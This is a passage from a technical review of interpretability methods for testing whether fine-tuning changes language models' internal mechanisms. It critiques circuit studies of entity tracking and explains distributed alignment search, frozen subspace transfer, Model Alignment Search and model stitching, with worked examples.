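The shared circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy but accounts for less than half of the improvement over Llama-7B. With only the circuit's 72 entries active, accuracy is 66% in Llama-7B, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat. The full fine-tuned models both reach 82%, and the remaining nine or ten points depend on other heads.

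To find those heads, Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in Goat and FLoat, this time training new masks. Each circuit had 175 entries. The new masks again assigned the object to Group A and position to Groups B and C.

| Group | Llama-7B: entries (selected by a mask) | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, object | 40 (40) | 68 (56) | 68 (60) |
| B, position | 7 (5) | 28 (15) | 29 (13) |
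| C, position | 20 (14) | 40 (18) | 40 (22) |
| D, unexplained | 5 (none) | 39 (none) | 38 (none) |

Each larger circuit contains 54 of Llama-7B's 72 entries and lacks 13 of the original 40 in Group A, so Prakash and colleagues overstate the overlap when they describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. They also overstate the evidence when they say that the additional components have the same functions. The masks leave 86 of Goat's 175 entries and 80 of FLoat's without an identified role, compared with 13 of 72 in Llama-7B. Some of these may duplicate information that the selected heads carry, but the masks don't show that they do.

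It is also doubtful that fine-tuning added a hundred heads to the mechanism. Path patching ranks heads but does not set a cutoff, and the team began with 90 candidates for Llama-7B but 200 for each of the other models. For Group D, they began with 5 heads in Llama-7B and 40 in each of the arithmetic models. Pruning removed none of the 5, one of Goat's 40 and two of FLoat's, so the group's apparent growth largely reflects where they set the cutoff. Goat's circuit also works in Llama-7B, where it scores 77%, compared with 66% for the full model. Many of the additional heads must therefore have been useful before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that Llama-7B also has heads that make the correct answer less likely, and that the test removes their effect by averaging their outputs. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by weakening that interference, which a search for helpful heads would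 not detect.

The circuit also leaves out other heads that can do the same job. When the researchers disabled all of Group A in FLoat, the full model still answered 51% of questions correctly, but the circuit alone answered only 8% correctly. They suggest that backup heads take over when the usual ones fail. They also treated every MLP as part of the circuit in every checkpoint, so they could not have detected a change in what the MLPs do.

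The evidence supports the conclusion that heads carrying the object or its position in Llama-7B carry the same information after three kinds of fine-tuning. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. It is still unclear whether the fine-tuned models also use something else, partly because the team tried only three hypotheses.

### How later work revised the positional account

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) soon found support in other models for the idea that order in the list matters. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, they used the same kind of seven-box prompts and found a direction in the hidden states along which the boxes line up by order. Pushing the state of the first box along this direction made Llama2-7B answer with the second object, then the third, and so on. Filler words at the start of the prompt moved every token but barely changed the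 boxes' values on this direction, so the direction encodes order, not token position. They found a similar pattern in FLoat-7B, but FLoat was made from the first Llama, not Llama 2, so these results don't compare a pretrained checkpoint with its fine-tuned version.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) separated order from content more cleanly, using stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. They patched the last token of Llama-3-70B-Instruct at different depths. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered with the drink at the source's position in the recipient's story. After layer 56, it answered with the source's drink in all 80 test cases. The model apparently stores a pointer to a position in the story, then replaces it with the word at that position. However, each story contains only two drinks, so the test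 distinguishes between only two positions.

Position alone stops working with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) argue that models combine three ways of finding the answer, and they designed input pairs to distinguish the three. In one pair's recipient input, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

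| Mechanism | What the swap copies from the source | Answer in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | the name in the question, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer itself, pie | pie |

To check that the reflexive mechanism copies a pointer rather than the word, they changed the source's answer to "cod", which does not appear in the recipient. Patching before the model had looked up its answer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did.

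The tests covered nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2 2B relied on position for groups at the beginning and end, but position accounted for only about 20% of its answers for groups in the middle. A formula that combines all three mechanisms predicted how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers after a swap, with an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone, the formula scored 0.44, worse than giving every answer the same probability (0.50).

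Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the earlier evidence for position in lists of seven had "low faithfulness", which fits the accuracies of 34% to 38% above. The design of the 2024 triples may explain why nobody noticed the other mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect the reflexive mechanism to help when the object comes before the thing the question mentions, as it does in the box prompts. But the sources in the 2024 triples share no objects with the recipient, so a copied pointer to "computer" would have nothing to point to, and none of the three triples could have revealed that mechanism. The label triple is a weak test too, because the question in its source is about a box that isn't in the source's list, and Group C relies on an earlier mention of the box.

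*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the positional test in Gemma-2 2B with ten groups. The test worked well when the question concerned one of the first three groups or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. Only 24% of input pairs gave the expected answer when swapped in both directions. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same average score but differ in the middle of the list, so a comparison should report the score for each position.

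Later evidence supports the four groups of heads more strongly than the claim that they carry only position. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found groups with the same arrangement in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2 2B. They also compared the heads that handle the initial list with those that handle a later instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama, the two Group D sets shared few heads, but swapping one for the other largely preserved accuracy. They concluded that Group D binds objects to boxes, which plausibly answers the question left open in Llama-7B. The result also shows that different heads can do the same job, so a frozen mask that fails to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanism is gone.

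In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used the earlier head roles as a guide to study a task in which the prompt swaps the contents of two boxes before asking about one of them. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of 672 heads reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random heads. The model still retrieved the object from its original mention in the list. Copying only the Group B heads' attention patterns, and not the information they read, made the model retrieve a different object.

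None of these later studies repeats the comparison between Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions with input pairs that separate the three mechanisms. The evidence for the 2024 result still comes from one task and four models from 2023. Even so, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) chose Goat-tuned models as teachers for smaller models because of this result, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the head roles as reference answers. A repeat would need to run both checkpoints on sources that reuse the recipient's names and objects, as in the example with Ann and Tim. It could show whether fine-tuning changes how much a model relies on each mechanism.

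It would also need something finer than a mask over whole heads. Patching a head copies its whole output, so if the head carries both a position and a pointer to the object, the swap moves both. Later versions of DCM avoid this by selecting among directions in the hidden state. Tang and colleagues trained their mask on principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and the 2025 study of beliefs used a similar set. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues apply the same kind of mask to individual neurons, principal components and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a hidden state into many simpler parts. In each case the mask can only select from directions the experimenter supplies. If none of them matches the variable, the experimenter has to learn the directions as well.

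## Learning a subspace in one checkpoint and testing it in both

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions that the experimenter would have to supply when using a mask. It rotates the hidden state so that the first few coordinates span the subspace to be swapped. With two checkpoints, the experimenter can learn a subspace in each, or learn it in one and test it unchanged in the other.

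### How DAS learns a rotation

The experimenter supplies a high-level model, a set of input pairs, a site and a number k, the size (or rank) of the subspace. In the procedure that Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, the network's weights stay frozen and only the rotation changes:

1. Start with a random rotation Q. For a hidden state of d numbers, this is a d × d matrix.
2. Run the network on the recipient and on the source, and record the hidden state at the site in each run.
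3. Rotate both states, overwrite the first k coordinates of the recipient's state with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Continue the recipient's run from the new state and read off the probability of the expected output.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.90 gives 0.11.
6. Adjust Q slightly to lower the loss, keep it a rotation, and repeat with more pairs.

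The third step, as a formula, is

h′ = Q⁻¹((I − D) Q h_recipient + D Q h_source)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each swapped coordinate and a 0 for each of the others. After training, the experimenter fixes Q and measures IIA on held-out pairs.

The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the formula simplifies to

h′ = h_recipient + P (h_source − h_recipient), with P = QᵀDQ

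The matrix P projects onto the subspace. The swap takes the difference between the two states, keeps the part in the subspace and adds it to the recipient's state. If k equals d, this is whole-state patching. Two runs of DAS can end with very different matrices Q and still make exactly the same swap, because rotating the coordinates within the subspace leaves P unchanged. Comparisons of DAS results between two checkpoints should therefore use the projections, or the angles between the subspaces, and not the rotations.

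Gradient descent does not set the site or k, and both affect IIA. In a network with 16 neurons per layer that solves hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 0.88 in the first layer with the smallest subspace they tried and 1.00 with the largest. In the second layer, no subspace scored above 0.57 (chance is 0.50). For a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best scores at layers 7, 9 and 11 were 0.67, 1.00 and 0.92.

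Even a perfect score can fail to show what a subspace encodes. The BERT subspace seemed to encode the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car". But when Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside it, they could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace encoded the two words separately. The same test had failed on the equality network, with an IIA of 0.51. This test is worth running on both checkpoints, because fine-tuning could replace a stored pair of words with a stored relation while the outer subspace still passed the original test.

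### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

For a state of 4,096 numbers, trying every possible k would mean thousands of training runs. Wu and colleagues removed this search in 2023 with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It replaces the zeros and ones in D with weights between 0 and 1. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries a and b, the weight of coordinate i is

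mᵢ = sigmoid((i − a)/β) · sigmoid((b − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Because the change is gradual, gradient descent can move the boundaries. With a = 0, b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 80 has a weight of 0.88 and coordinate 120 has a weight of 0.12. Training lowers β step by step, which sharpens the edges. The experimenter then rounds every weight to 0 or 1 for testing.

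Wu and colleagues used this method to test their four algorithms for Alpaca's price task. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs. They then checked whether the subspaces still worked on inputs unlike those used to find them.

| Hypothesis or test | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
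| Price exceeds the lower bound | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each bound checked separately | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Interval stored as one variable | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Lower bound, trained and tested on $5.49 to $8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The same subspace, tested on $2.51 to $5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both bounds, with irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both bounds, with "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

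The test with new answer words is the most informative, because a subspace that only raised the probability of the token "Yes" would have failed it. The scores fell in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca presumably converts the result into a particular word. The successful subspaces took up only 5% to 10% of the hidden state. The two checks seemed to be complete by layer 10, shortly after the price, and to reappear later at the final token.

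At that site, a random rotation lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which cannot do the task. Its IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The subspaces found in this random network scored 0 on all the tests with changed inputs, and also 0 in a second random network.

That last test amounts to a frozen transfer between two networks that share an architecture but no training. Neither control used the pretrained LLaMA from which Alpaca was made, so the study does not show whether the boundary checks existed before fine-tuning. The tests with new prices and new answer words changed only the inputs, whereas comparing checkpoints requires changing the weights and keeping the inputs fixed.

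### Separate training and frozen transfer

With two checkpoints there are four combinations of where the subspace comes from and where it is tested.

| | Tested in the pretrained checkpoint | Tested in the fine-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in the pretrained checkpoint | Does the pretrained model have the variable? | Do the pretrained model's directions still work after fine-tuning? |
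| Learned in the fine-tuned checkpoint | Did the fine-tuned model's directions already work before fine-tuning? | Does the fine-tuned model have the variable? |

Separate training gives the top-left and bottom-right scores, and frozen transfer gives the other two. Suppose guessing scores 0.50 and separate training gives 0.90 in the pretrained checkpoint and 0.92 in the fine-tuned one. If both transfers score about 0.90, the same directions work in both checkpoints. If both score about 0.50, each checkpoint has a variable that passes the test, but the directions that encode it differ. If separate training scores 0.50 in the pretrained checkpoint and 0.92 in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning may have created the variable, or the pretrained checkpoint may perform the task too poorly for the swap to show anything.

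The two transfers can also disagree. For example, the pretrained checkpoint might store a variable in one direction, and fine-tuning might add a second copy in another, with later layers reading both. Intervening on the original direction in the fine-tuned model would then change only one copy, which might not be enough to change the answer. A two-dimensional subspace learned in the fine-tuned model would cover both copies, so it would also work in the pretrained checkpoint. An experimenter who ran only the transfer from the fine-tuned model to the pretrained checkpoint would conclude that nothing had changed.

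All four scores should use the same pairs and the same k. Each checkpoint also needs its own baseline from random k-dimensional subspaces, since one checkpoint may be easier to disturb than the other. If the experimenter reports the angle between the two learned subspaces, a useful comparison is the angle between subspaces learned from different random starts in a single checkpoint. If two DAS runs on the same model find subspaces 40 degrees apart, a 40-degree angle between checkpoints is not evidence of change.

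Even if every cell has a high score, the scores depend on how much freedom the rotation had and what loss it was trained with. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), for instance, reports that DAS can produce larger effects than whole-state patching at the same place.

### Why a failed transfer does not show a different algorithm

Frozen transfer can fail when fine-tuning has only rotated the encoding, as in the small "and" network. Suppose a fine-tuned model stores a yes-or-no variable along the direction (1, 0), with −1 for no and +1 for yes, and later layers read only the sign of the first coordinate. If the recipient's state is (−1, 0) and the source's is (1, 0), a correct swap should change the answer from no to yes.

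The pretrained checkpoint stored the same variable 60 degrees away, along u = (0.5, 0.87). When we transfer this direction, the swap becomes

h′ = h_recipient + (u · (h_source − h_recipient)) u

The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its component along u is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The new state is (−1, 0) + (0.5, 0.87) = (−0.5, 0.87). Its first coordinate is still negative, so the answer stays no. The swap fails in the same way for every pair whose answer should flip. If we instead learn the subspace by running DAS in the fine-tuned model, it can find (1, 0), and every swap succeeds.

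In general, when the directions are θ degrees apart, the first coordinate ends at −1 + 2cos²θ. This is +0.17 at 40 degrees, so the answer flips, and −0.17 at 50 degrees, so it doesn't. In this example, IIA on the pairs that should flip therefore drops from 100% to 0% at 45 degrees, even though the directions change gradually. Reporting how far each swap moves the probability of the expected output would show the gradual change.

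The low score also doesn't reflect how much the checkpoints share. At 60 degrees, the swap moves the value cos²60° = 25% of the way to its target. A random direction in a state of 4,096 numbers would move it about 0.02% of the way on average, because it is almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular to the correct direction. A transferred direction at 60 degrees is strong evidence of a common origin, even if the IIA is zero.

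The failed swap also raised the second coordinate from 0 to 0.87, which damages any other information the fine-tuned model stores there. A transfer can fail because it changes the variable too little or because it disturbs other information. Checking whether unrelated parts of the answer stay the same helps distinguish these two causes.

If subspaces trained separately in each checkpoint succeed but a frozen subspace fails to transfer, the next step is to test whether some translation connects the two checkpoints' codes. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) does this with learned maps.

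### One direction across a model family

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, tried frozen transfer with a one-dimensional subspace. They studied how a model chooses between what the prompt states and what the model learned in training. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, asks for the capital of France, and adds an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. The answer should be Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. The hypothesised variable is the intent, or which of the two sources to use. Their score, pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

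They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, on 2,048 examples of this task. To find where to intervene, they copied attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. They then used the same kind of swap and loss as DAS to learn a direction u in the hidden state after layer 16, using questions that the model answered correctly under both instructions.

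For the transfer, they instead removed the instruction from the prompt and set the state's coordinate along u to a fixed number, +6 to make the model follow the context and −6 to make it follow prior knowledge. They chose these values on validation data and applied the same direction to other models in the family.

| Checkpoint and prompt | Pair accuracy with the direction set by hand |
|---|---|
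| Instruct model fine-tuned on the task | 83% (95% with a written instruction) |
| Instruct model, no examples in the prompt | 73%, well above its score with a written instruction |
| Pretrained model, no examples | 0% |
| Pretrained model, ten examples | Above 83%, and above its score with a written instruction |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on the task | Relatively ineffective |

The pretrained model's two results use the same weights and direction and differ only in the prompt, so the 0% cannot mean that the direction is missing from that checkpoint. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the lack of instruction training. They also used the chat template for the pretrained models, which may have made the task harder. Pair accuracy is also strict, because a model that always followed the context would get half the answers right and still score 0%. Someone who tested the pretrained model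 with only the bare prompt would have reported a failed transfer and might have concluded that instruction training created the variable.

The weak result in the fine-tuned pretrained model is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that its weights are the furthest from those of the fine-tuned instruct model, where they learned the direction. If so, this could be a real case of the rotated variable in the two-dimensional example. Learning a new direction in the fine-tuned pretrained model would test this, but the transfer experiment used only the instruct model's direction, so it filled only one row of the table of four combinations.

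Setting a coordinate by hand is also an easier test than swapping it. In the two-dimensional example, the source's coordinate along u is 0.5, which is too small to flip the answer. Any value above 1.5 would flip it, and a value of 6 would push the first coordinate to +2.25. A large enough fixed value can therefore flip the answer even along a badly aligned direction, provided it does no serious damage elsewhere. The 73% in the instruct model shows that the direction controls the choice there, but not that the model sets this coordinate near +6 or −6 when given a written instruction.

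Minder and colleagues also measured the coordinate under both written instructions in each configuration of the Llama family. Pair accuracy was higher when the coordinate's average values under the two instructions were further apart, with a correlation of 0.908, so models that are good at the task do seem to use this direction without any intervention. The researchers learned a new direction for each of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B and found comparable results, with each direction working in both the instruct and pretrained versions. They call the subspace "fundamental", which is a stronger claim than the transfers support, since the checkpoints within a family descend from one another. The evidence does make it likely that pretraining had already produced a direction that the models learned to set in later training.

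### Transfer that works in one direction only

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both transfers using directions computed from average hidden states instead of DAS. For truthfulness, they subtracted the mean hidden state on false statements from the mean on true ones, and for refusal they compared harmful requests with harmless ones. These directions are not trained against the model's output, so they can reflect any difference between the two groups of inputs.

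One study compared pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their instruction-tuned versions, and added smaller and larger models for refusal. The pretrained and tuned checkpoints had similar truthfulness directions, which could be exchanged. Their refusal directions differed. The tuned model's direction worked in the pretrained model, but the pretrained model's direction had little effect in the tuned one.

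One possible reason is that pretrained models rarely refuse. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, and in a model that doesn't decide whether to refuse, the difference between the averages may mostly capture topic. The tuned model's direction could capture the decision to refuse, and pushing a pretrained model along it might still make a refusal more likely. If so, the pretrained model can produce refusals but does not yet connect them to harmful requests. A study that took the direction from only one model and tested it in both would have missed this asymmetry, and if that model were the tuned one, the study would have reported a shared refusal mechanism.

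### Scanning every layer in both checkpoints

Frozen transfer usually assumes that the variable stays at the same layer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check this assumption. It studies three successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish the intermediate stages: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences between answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

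The researchers tested where each checkpoint forms a representation of an instruction. In one task, the model reads an animal's name and must say either what colour the animal is or whether it can fly, depending on the instruction. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the instruction. They then gave the model the animal's name with only a filler token in front of it, copied the recorded state into the filler token, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. This is whole-state patching, which uses no learned subspace. They repeated the test for every layer and every pair of layers, on eight tasks.

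The two post-trained checkpoints tended to form these representations in similar groups of layers, but these groups differed from the pretrained model's and were more spread out. An experimenter using DAS who found the best layer in the pretrained checkpoint and tested only that layer in the fine-tuned one could therefore get a low IIA from both frozen transfer and separate training. They would then report that the variable had disappeared, when it had moved to other layers.

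Copying two layers together also had a larger effect than the summed effects of copying each alone. For the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked well as a pair but much less well separately. This held in all the checkpoints, so a scan of single layers can underrate a site in any of them. The evidence for this pair effect is stronger than the evidence for the shift between layers, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the pair effect statistically across samples but seem to have judged the shift from maps of the scores.

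Du and colleagues found almost no such shift for facts. They copied hidden states between true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and mapped the layers and tokens where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. The maps of Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because they set every score in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and most sites have little effect in any checkpoint. Single sites differed by up to half of the full scale, but the important sites were the same across checkpoints.

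The two findings need not conflict. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, while most facts about cities are learned in pretraining, so it would be unsurprising if variables for instruction following moved and those for city facts stayed where they were. But an experimenter can't know beforehand which kind of variable they have, so the scan has to cover every layer in both checkpoints.

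Training DAS at every site takes 576 runs for a model with 32 layers, using three token positions, three random starts and two checkpoints. Whole-state patching needs no training and can narrow down the sites. If copying the entire state at a site leaves the output unchanged on all pairs, the site is unlikely to carry the variable by itself. If the best layers differ, for example 10 in the pretrained checkpoint and 13 in the fine-tuned one, researchers should test the frozen subspace at both layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a direction from layer 10 may still carry the variable at layer 13.

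### Separate training on the carry digit

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the study that could not isolate the carry digit, Niall Dalton used separate training on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One had only had SFT, while the final version had also had preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The variable was the carry entering the tens or hundreds column of a four-digit sum that the model works out in writing. Dalton chose pairs in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. An intervention that has no effect therefore scores zero, and one that changes other digits fails too. He trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs in each checkpoint, used 256 more to select the site and the best of three random starts, and tested on 64.

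| | SFT checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 7 | 7 |
| Size of the subspace, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Expected answer after the swap | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Neither search located the carry, since even the better subspace failed on seven of every eight test pairs. That both searches chose the same layer and nearly the same size is therefore little evidence of a shared mechanism. The subspaces also took up about half of the state, while those that worked in Alpaca needed only 5% to 10%, which is another reason to doubt them. The scores don't show that the later training strengthened a carry variable either, because the gap between 1.6% and 12.5% is only seven test pairs.

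At the last token of the prompt, probes read the incoming carry correctly 71% of the time in the SFT checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, so the information was at least partly there. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes did little better than guessing. Dalton trained DAS within the written working, just before or just after the model computed a column, rather than at the end of the prompt, where the probes did better. He also tried only layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, so in both checkpoints the search would have missed a carry that was readable at layer 11 but used up by layer 15.

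## Moving a variable's value from one checkpoint into the other

Frozen transfer reuses a direction but never moves a value between checkpoints, because the recipient and source inputs both run in the same checkpoint. It can therefore miss a change in what the values mean. Suppose the pretrained checkpoint stores yes as +1 and no as −1 along some direction, and fine-tuning reverses the signs. Swapping that coordinate between two runs of the same checkpoint still works, so frozen transfer scores perfectly in both checkpoints. But a yes copied from the pretrained checkpoint into the fine-tuned one would mean no there. Satchel Grant's *Model Alignment Search* describes a method (MAS) for exchanging values between models through learned maps.

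### One map per model and four kinds of swap

MAS gives each model its own alignment map and reserves the same few coordinates in both for the variable. Each map is a scaled rotation, Q = aU, where U is a rotation and a is a number that stretches or shrinks the whole state. To move a value, the experimenter applies each model's map to its own state, copies the shared block of coordinates from source to recipient, and undoes the recipient's map:

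h′ = Q_R⁻¹((I − D) Q_R h_recipient + D Q_S h_source)

Here model S runs the source input, model R runs the recipient input, and D marks the shared block. When S and R are the same model, this is the DAS swap.

In the two-dimensional example where frozen transfer failed, the pretrained checkpoint stored its variable along a direction 60 degrees from the one the fine-tuned checkpoint used. MAS can rotate the pretrained state by 60 degrees and leave the fine-tuned state unchanged. A pretrained run whose answer is yes then has a first coordinate of +1. Copying that coordinate into the fine-tuned state (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), which changes the answer to yes. If the fine-tuned checkpoint stored its values as −3 and +3, scaling the pretrained state by 3 would make the values match.

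Two checkpoints allow four kinds of swap: within the pretrained one, within the fine-tuned one, and between them in each direction. MAS averages the losses from all four and uses that average to train both maps together, keeping the models' weights frozen. In the number experiments, Grant trained each pair of maps on 10,000 swaps, measured IIA on held-out swaps, and always reported the lowest of the four IIAs. For example, IIAs of 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.40 would be reported as 0.40, because their mean of 0.80 would obscure the low score in one direction.

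The within-model swaps are needed even though the aim is to compare two models, because swaps between the models can succeed in both directions even when the swapped coordinates don't carry the variable in any useful sense. Suppose v is the variable's value, either +1 or −1. On ordinary inputs, model A has the state (v, 0, v), and its answer is the sign of the sum of the third coordinate and twice the second. Model B has the state (v, v, 0), and its answer is the sign of the first coordinate. The shared block is the first two coordinates. In each row below, the source has v = +1 and the recipient has v = −1, so a correct swap gives +1.

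| Swap | Block copied | Recipient's new state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A into B | (+1, 0) | (+1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| B into A | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | +1 |
| B into B | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1, 0) | +1 |
| A into A | (+1, 0) | (+1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Model A computes its answer from its third coordinate, which the block leaves out. The block contains a copy of v that A never uses and a coordinate that could change A's answer but is always zero in ordinary runs. Only the last swap exposes the problem. Including that swap in the loss pushes training towards a block that contains the third coordinate.

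Grant acknowledges that, even with this pressure, MAS may not remove all the irrelevant activity from the block. The pressure disappears if the block covers the entire state, because a within-model swap then copies everything and always works. The experimenter should therefore use the smallest block that keeps IIA high.

### What a successful stitch leaves open

Model stitching is an older way of joining two networks. It runs an input through the first part of one network, applies a learned map to the resulting state, and feeds the result into the last part of another. Usually only the map is trained, so that the combined network gives either the right answers or the first network's answers. Unlike in MAS, the map runs in only one direction, and its output replaces the recipient's whole state.

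Grant shows why this makes the test easier. Suppose we rotate each network's state so that the coordinates it uses for the task come first and the unused ones follow. If the recipient uses a single coordinate, the stitch computes it as

z_recipient,1 = x₁·z_source,1 + x₂·z_source,2 + ... + x_d·z_source,d

The sum runs over all of the source's coordinates. If the source network uses only its first coordinate, a faithful translation would set x₂ and all later weights to zero. But training depends only on the recipient's answer, so any coordinate that predicts the answer can contribute, even if the source network doesn't use it. In the example above, a stitch from A to B could read A's first coordinate.

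Stitching is easier still because it replaces the whole state, so it needs to produce only one adequate state for each answer. A MAS swap replaces only part of the state, so the new values have to work with whatever the recipient's run has left in the other coordinates.

Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a single state of 128 numbers. The networks had learned to read between 1 and 20 objects and then produce the same number of response tokens. DAS and MAS needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while stitching transferred it nearly perfectly with a rank-2 map. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the MAS score is the worst of four directions, while the stitching score is for the one direction its map was trained on. This can't fully explain the gap, because DAS works within a single network and also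 needed four dimensions.

Researchers have often taken a successful stitch to mean that two networks represent similar information. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022) found some odd successes, including stitches from late layers of one image classifier into much earlier layers of another. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) challenged this interpretation most directly in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits, which it did with 99% accuracy. They then stitched the first into the second using only the colour patches. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although its input contained no digits.

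They also replaced the first network with random vectors, generated as one noisy cluster for each class, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which it normally classifies with 76% accuracy. With the random vectors, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest junctions, 97% at the third and 100% at the remaining three. Stitching a photograph classifier into a birdsong classifier also gave higher accuracy than the birdsong classifier alone, 88% compared with 78%, but only when the birdsong classifier was reduced to its last layer.

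The experiment closest to a comparison of checkpoints used a single network. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and stitched the halves back together with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 should produce the answer 8. This worked, especially in later layers, so the map between the halves misrepresented the digit even though both came from the same network.

One proposed explanation is that stitching succeeds when the source's states form well-separated clusters, regardless of what produced the clusters. Adding more noise around the random clusters reduced accuracy. Failed stitches are also hard to interpret, because training may have failed to find a map that exists.

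MAS can still have the shifted-label problem. If every pair of a variable's ten values is the same distance apart, some rotation will match the 7s in one model with the 8s in the other, and swaps in all four directions can then agree with the shifted labels. A variable whose values lie in order along a line would be harder to mismatch this way.

In response to these results, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes training the stitch so that the stitched network reproduces the recipient's own internal states from the junction up to the next-to-last layer. It argues that training on outputs is too permissive, while matching the two networks' states directly is too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. Another option, from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to stitch from a randomly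 initialised network as well, which measures how much the stitch can learn by itself.

### When both networks have the variable but cannot exchange it

MAS is most informative when used with DAS. If DAS finds the variable in both models but MAS scores poorly between them, the most likely explanation is that both have the variable but encode it differently.

Grant found this pattern in recurrent networks trained on three related tasks. Multi-Object is the counting task described above. In Modulo, the number of responses is the remainder when the count is divided by 4, and in Rounding it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant used DAS to find a single numerical variable in each network. Exchanging that variable with MAS gave lower scores when the networks were trained on different tasks, and Grant concluded that these networks represent numbers differently.

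A simpler explanation for Modulo is that the network tracks only the remainder, which is enough to solve its task. It would then be in the same state after 2 objects as after 6. DAS would still succeed, because the expected output depends only on the remainder. But this value would not determine whether a Multi-Object network should respond twice or six times, so the exchange would fail regardless of how the value is encoded. Reporting only the worst direction makes this explanation hard to check, since copying from Multi-Object to Modulo might work.

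The Rounding result is better evidence of a different encoding. Counts of 3 and 4 both round to 3, but one more object makes them 4 and 5, which round to 3 and 6. A Rounding network therefore needs to distinguish such counts while it is still reading objects, as a Multi-Object network does.

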